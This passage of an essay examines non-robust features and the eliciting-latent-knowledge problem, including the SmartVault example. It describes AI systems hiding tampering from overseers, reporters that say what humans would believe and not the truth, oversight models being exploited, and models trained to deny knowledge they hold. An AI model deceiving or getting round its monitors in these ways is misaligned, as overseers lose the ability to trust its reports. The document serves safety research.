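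*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends a weaker claim about similar structure in different models, but objects to the Platonic version on philosophical grounds. It argues that the Platonic version is unclear because the events that produce the data are not a representation, so representations cannot converge to them. Wentworth's hypothesis avoids this problem because, under it, representations converge to summaries of the world.

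Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a difficulty for both hypotheses. If both dogs and a horse in poor light activate some internal state, the state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and always be right. Showing that two systems have similar states does not settle which it represents. Adversarial examples pose the same problem in practice. Two networks may both respond to a perturbed panda as they do to a gibbon, and we cannot tell from their agreement whether they share a mistake or a strange category. Landau and Keren suggest studying what the rest of the system does with the state.

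Most of this evidence also provides little direct information about fragile patterns, because researchers compared the models on ordinary pictures and text. Two networks, or a network and a person, could have the same neighbours for every item in such a collection and still respond differently to perturbed pictures. Strong convergence on ordinary inputs is therefore compatible with premises 1 and 2.

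### Whether anything could refute the hypothesis

Wentworth called the hypothesis an empirical claim and proposed ways to test it. Researchers could simulate a physical system in detail, calculate which information matters at a distance, and check whether it matches familiar concepts. They could also train networks in the simulated world and see which abstractions the networks learn. The eventual goal was a measurement tool that could find abstractions in any environment. A reviewer complained that *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* did not explain what would count as success or failure.

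According to a 2024 forum essay, defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis could explain away almost any failure. If a system with a black-and-white camera does not learn "blue", they can blame the camera. If someone who has never seen a laptop has no concept of one, defenders can blame the environment. If a system learns no abstractions because it has enough memory to store the right action for every situation, they can say that it faced no pressure to be efficient.

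The essay's last case concerns goals. Two agents with the same view and memory limits play a game on a 6-by-6-pixel grid. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the outer rim white and the middle square black. The first will probably learn the concept "top half" and the second "middle square". The author argued that if the hypothesis applies only to systems with similar senses, environments, limits and goals, it comes close to saying that identical systems think alike.

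One answer from defenders was that the two agents would need each other's concepts if they played on the same board, because each would have to predict the other. Another was that deaf-blind people can learn to use the same concepts as everyone else, so even large sensory differences need not matter to a general intelligence. A third was that the hypothesis predicts a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that weaker systems use different subsets of it. Finding systems that use a continuous range of concepts would then count against the hypothesis.

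Non-robust features might test that last prediction. The least robust ones seem to vary with a network's architecture and training method, so they look more like a continuous range than a short list. But nobody has shown that they are concepts in the relevant sense rather than just cues, so a defender of the hypothesis could reasonably exclude them.

The explanations that defenders give for fragile patterns can be tested separately. If networks rely on these patterns because they are too weak to learn better concepts, they should rely on them less as they improve, even without adversarial training. The evidence so far is against this explanation, since robustness has depended much more on adversarial training than on size. If the cause is the kind of data, networks that learn from something closer to human experience should rely on fragile patterns less. Training that imitates the development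 of a child's eyesight has brought one network close to human levels of shape bias. This is encouraging, but a network with that bias may still rely on fragile patterns.

The hypothesis would clearly fail if a system learned from rich, varied experience, performed well at a wide range of tasks, and still depended on concepts that people could not grasp even with instruments and time. Image classifiers do not meet the first two conditions, and nobody has shown that they meet the third.

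## What non-robust features mean for eliciting latent knowledge

People could work with an AI system whose categories differ from theirs if it reliably answered questions in their terms. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human observer would believe. This problem would be harder if there were an ontology gap, meaning that the model's categories differ from ours in ways that make translation between them hard. Non-robust features matter here because they may be an early example of information that is hard to translate, and because the model that does the translating may itself rely on fragile patterns.

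### A vault, a predictor and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. The SmartVault guards a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches over many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would still look fine.

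To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. In that sense it knows about the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train the reporter only on scenes that they understand, and two very different reporters would answer perfectly on all of those scenes:

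- The direct translator works out what the predictor's state implies about the diamond.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe about the diamond.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree when the video is misleading, which is when people most need the truth. Both reporters have the same training loss, so training gives no reason to prefer the direct translator. If the people who label the scenes ever make a mistake, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it copies the mistake.

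Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work however the predictor works internally. One person proposes a method, and another tries to describe a possible predictor for which the method would produce a bad reporter. They consider only plain questions with clear answers, such as where the diamond is. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution to this worst-case version of the problem exists.

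### Why different categories make honesty harder to learn

Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state once it has worked out what will happen, $v(z)$ the video it predicts, and $q$ a question. The two reporters then give these answers:

$$\text{direct translator: } A\big(q,\,c(z)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{human simulator: } A\big(q,\,b(v(z))\big)$$

The function $c$ translates the predictor's state into human terms, $b$ gives the beliefs a person would form after watching the video, and $A$ turns a description in human terms into an answer. The direct translator has to contain $c$, while the human simulator has to contain $b$.

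Only $c$ depends on the predictor's categories. If the predictor has a category for diamonds, $c$ may just look up the answer. If the predictor instead records what is at every point in space, $c$ has to search those points for the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault.

Engineers can penalise complexity during training so that it selects the simpler reporter. If $b$ takes a million parameters, the direct translator is selected if $c$ takes 100,000, but not if it takes ten million. A more elaborate predictor may need a larger $c$, but $b$ stays the same size because people have not changed.

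Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. In their version, people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. The predictor tracks every cell. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, and the length of these rules grows more slowly, so the human simulator is simpler when the objects are large enough.

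Better training data may not solve the problem. People could tamper with the vault themselves and label the results, since they would know what they had done. But a reporter could still fit these labels by making the best possible inferences with human concepts, and then miss tampering that depends on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people that physics, but explaining something may take far more computing power than predicting it. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. People could also adopt the predictor's own model of the world, but in the worst case that model has no category for "diamond".

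*Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, lists arbitrarily severe ontology mismatches among the conditions that make eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) especially hard. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers an extreme case where a faithful translation between ontologies is too long to fit in the system. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, translation should be much easier, and *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* proposes looking for natural abstractions inside the predictor.

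### Patterns that have no name

Christiano and colleagues do not mention adversarial examples or non-robust features. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which a model's thinking does not consist of anything people would recognise as abstractions. They suggest in a footnote that such a model might reason directly about a "messy tapestry of correlations". Their main evidence is that people can interpret only some of what happens inside large language models, but they also find it plausible that these models mostly use human concepts.

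Later writers came closer to connecting non-robust features with eliciting latent knowledge. Krueger's *Reasons not to trust AI* treats adversarial inputs as evidence of alien concepts, and FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that models used to oversee other models are open to attack. Krueger writes about trust in AI systems and FAR.AI about helper models in general, so applying either argument to the reporter takes a further step.

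Non-robust features show that networks can use predictive information that people have no ready name for. If a predictor's knowledge of the diamond were spread over many such patterns, a translation that kept only familiar patterns could lose most of it. In the weak-cue model of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of 10,000 weak cues gives the right label 99.9% of the time. If people had names for only 100 of the cues and the translation dropped the rest, the average would be right about 62% of the time.

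However, a reporter could add up all 10,000 cues and answer "yes" or "no" without naming them. That takes only one weight per cue, which is a small number for a large network. Translation would be harder if the meaning of each pattern depended on many others. The experiments on image classifiers do not show how common that is.

Christiano and colleagues also accept that a translation can leave a lot out. They imagine people who think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI system that has a model of viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the system can reasonably report that miasma was present, because the word roughly picks out whatever causes such outbreaks. It should not report miasma if someone poisoned the guests. The system doesn't have to explain viruses, but it must preserve the difference between an ordinary outbreak and a poisoning. In the same way, a reporter can leave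 out a fragile pattern unless doing so changes the answer to a question people care about.

### Whether a pixel pattern is knowledge

One can object that an imperceptible pattern of pixels is not hidden knowledge about the world in the way that "someone has covered the camera" is hidden knowledge about the vault. A faint texture that makes a network more likely to answer "frog" is a property of a picture, and the network can respond to it without knowing more about frogs than we do.

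The criteria that Christiano and colleagues use for knowledge partly support this objection. They list conditions that together would strongly suggest that a model knows the right answer, though they don't treat the list as a definition. The question must be about something in the world with observable effects. The model must understand how people use the relevant words. Some feature of its calculations must be "robustly correlated" with what the question is about, and that correlation must help the model achieve a low loss. An image classifier fails the language condition. A fragile pattern may also fail the correlation condition, depending on whether "robustly" covers only situations that arise naturally or also ones that an attacker constructs.

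Some adversarial examples cause a network to make an error that reflects no unfamiliar fact we would need to translate. These include the bugs that Nakkiran constructed and the attacks on superposition that Stevinson and colleagues studied.

A pattern that people cannot see may still be evidence for a fact they care about. Suppose a thief makes the camera replay ten seconds of old footage in a loop. Every camera adds faint random grain to its pictures, and in the looped footage the grain repeats exactly every ten seconds. A viewer would not notice the repetition, but a predictor might detect it. The grain is a cue, and the latent knowledge is that the camera is showing a recording. People can understand that fact, so the difficulty is getting the reporter to output it.

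In Fort's example of a dog that a classifier labels a car, the network still contains the information that the image shows a dog, but a fragile pattern keeps that information from reaching the output. This hidden information about a familiar category is closer to latent knowledge than the fragile pattern is.

### A reporter that relies on the wrong cue

The objection is weaker against the other reason for concern, because a reporter is a learned classifier and can rely on a fragile cue even if the predictor's concepts are entirely human.

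Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure switch, and the predictor tracks whether the switch is closed. In every training scene, the switch is closed when the diamond is there and open when it is gone. A reporter that reads only the predictor's record of the switch answers "Is the diamond there?" correctly every time in training.

| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Switch reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
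| Training: diamond on the switch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: diamond gone, switch open | No | No | No |
| New: thief leaves a brick on the switch, in full view | No | No | Yes |
| New: thief leaves a perfect glass copy | No | Yes | Yes |
| New: diamond in place, but the switch has jammed open | Yes | Yes | No |

The switch reporter is wrong in all three new scenes, including two that would not fool anyone watching the video. Its errors are also harder to predict than those of the human simulator, which is wrong only where a person would be.

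The switch reporter is easier to fix than the human simulator in one respect, though. People can correctly label the scenes with the brick and the jammed switch, so adding those scenes to the training set would penalise the switch reporter, much as adversarial training penalises reliance on fragile patterns. The human simulator would still give the correct answers on those scenes, and people cannot correctly label the glass copy from the video alone.

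Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside reporters that generalise in arbitrary ways, such as one that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it answers "banana". They expect realistic regularisation to rule that reporter out. This is reasonable for the banana rule, which adds a pointless exception to an otherwise good reporter. But the switch rule is simpler than the direct translator, so a penalty on complexity would favour it.

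The switch is an ordinary object, and the reporter fails because the scene changes, not because of a tiny perturbation. But tiny perturbations could also make a reporter fail. If it adds up thousands of the predictor's activations, tiny changes to all of them could together flip its answer, as tiny changes to pixels do in an image classifier.

In the SmartVault, the search for highly rated plans could find such errors without anyone intending it. The search has less freedom than an attacker who edits pixels, because it can affect the predictor's activations only through its choice of actions. But the search does not need to be sophisticated. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that the program that attacked KataGo started from random play and was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% against a version hardened against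 such attacks. It also reports that models trained to score text by human preferences give high scores to some gibberish.

The danger is greater when people use the reporter's answers to choose plans or train the main system, because this creates direct pressure to exploit the reporter. A single check after training creates much less pressure. But FAR.AI points out that a company would be reluctant to abandon an expensive system that failed one check and would probably adjust the training and try again, which gives the system more chances to pass by mistake.

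Christiano and colleagues suggest training many different reporters and rejecting any plan if one of them reports tampering. If five reporters each miss a tenth of thefts and their errors are independent, all five will miss the same theft only once in 100,000 thefts. But if all five rely on the switch, they will all miss the same tenth. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained in similar ways, so the reporters would need to differ in more than their random starting points.

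The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from its early 2022 contest for solutions, describes another proposal, which is close to requiring robustness. Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, so that its answers change little when the world changes little. For example, a thief might repeatedly put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, whereas the human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe".

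It is hard to define a small change. The obvious measure is the distance between the predictor's internal states, but the Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny edit with a large effect on the meaning. A similar problem occurs in practice. Engstrom and colleagues found pictures of a dog and a crab that a standard image network represents almost identically. A reporter reading those activations under a continuity rule would have to give nearly the same answers about both.

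### When the predictor learns new concepts

A reporter that works today could fail after the predictor changes. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* asks how likely a system is to suddenly develop new concepts that break a working reporter. It distinguishes learning that a particular thing exists, such as a dog called Fido, from revising a whole class of things, such as deciding that there are no dogs. The second kind of change is the dangerous one. For example, a reporter might locate the diamond by comparing two particular numbers in the predictor's state. If a new theory of matter leads the predictor to use those numbers for something else, the reporter's answers become meaningless.

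The essay predicts that this risk will vary with the kind of concept. Once a system can reliably recognize dogs, chairs or people, there may be no better features for it to use than the ones people use, so these perceptual concepts should stay human-like as the system improves. Concepts in physics and mathematics are more likely to become alien. People have replaced their basic physical concepts since ancient Greece, but not their concept of a dog. The essay also predicts that systems will invent concepts for particular activities, as people invented "pawn" for chess.

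Non-robust features count somewhat against the optimistic half of this forecast. Standard networks classify ordinary photographs of dogs more accurately than robust networks, partly by using patterns people don't see. The features people use are therefore not obviously the best for that task. But the forecast applies only to systems that already identify dogs robustly, and standard image classifiers don't.

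Both halves of the forecast matter in the vault example. "The diamond is on the pedestal" is a perceptual claim, so asking whether it is true should still make sense to a more advanced system. But the theft might depend on physics that only the system understands, and the reporter would then have to read its answer from a state that includes that physics. Engineers could retrain the reporter each time they update the predictor, but that would not be enough if the predictor builds new models of the world while it is running. Christiano and colleagues expect that case to need further methods.

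*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that alien concepts would probably defeat attempts to trace a system's reasoning directly, but might matter less for automated approaches such as ELK. That seems right if the automated reporter has learned to translate the system's concepts correctly into human ones. But its answers would sound just as familiar if it had instead learned to simulate a human observer.

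### Reading knowledge from internal states

Experiments on language models show that a model's internal state can contain a correct answer that its output does not. Researchers usually look for such answers with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes an experiment by Mallen and colleagues, who fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Probes on the middle layers often tracked the right answer regardless of the model's output.

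This result is encouraging, but it comes from an easy version of the problem. The researchers knew the right answers, and a well-informed observer would too, so a probe that tracks what such an observer would believe scores the same as one that tracks the truth. The probe is also a learned classifier, so it could rely on a cue that happens to match the truth in the test.

Other methods produce answers in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside a model to reveal what the model knows, while the earlier LatentQA and Activation Oracles train a separate decoder to interpret the activations. One argument for the internal persona is that earlier work found that models explain their own computations better than other models do. But the persona is still a reporter trained on examples, so it could also learn to say what people find plausible.

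*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) more clearly separates the truth from what an observer would believe. The researchers trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. In one family, the models wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. In all three settings, the most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model complete it, which often revealed the secret. These techniques don't read the model's internal states, so access to those states is not always the best way to find out what a model knows.

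These secrets are easy to put into words, so the experiment does not test translation across an ontology gap. Perturbed images could provide a test closer to the vault. Researchers could train a reporter on a classifier's activations to answer "Has someone altered this picture?", using only unaltered pictures and ones with obvious changes, then test it on pictures with changes too small to see. A human simulator would answer "no" to these, while a direct translator would answer "yes" if the classifier's activations reflected the change. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial images activate far more features than ordinary ones, so the activations may well contain a signal the reporter could use.
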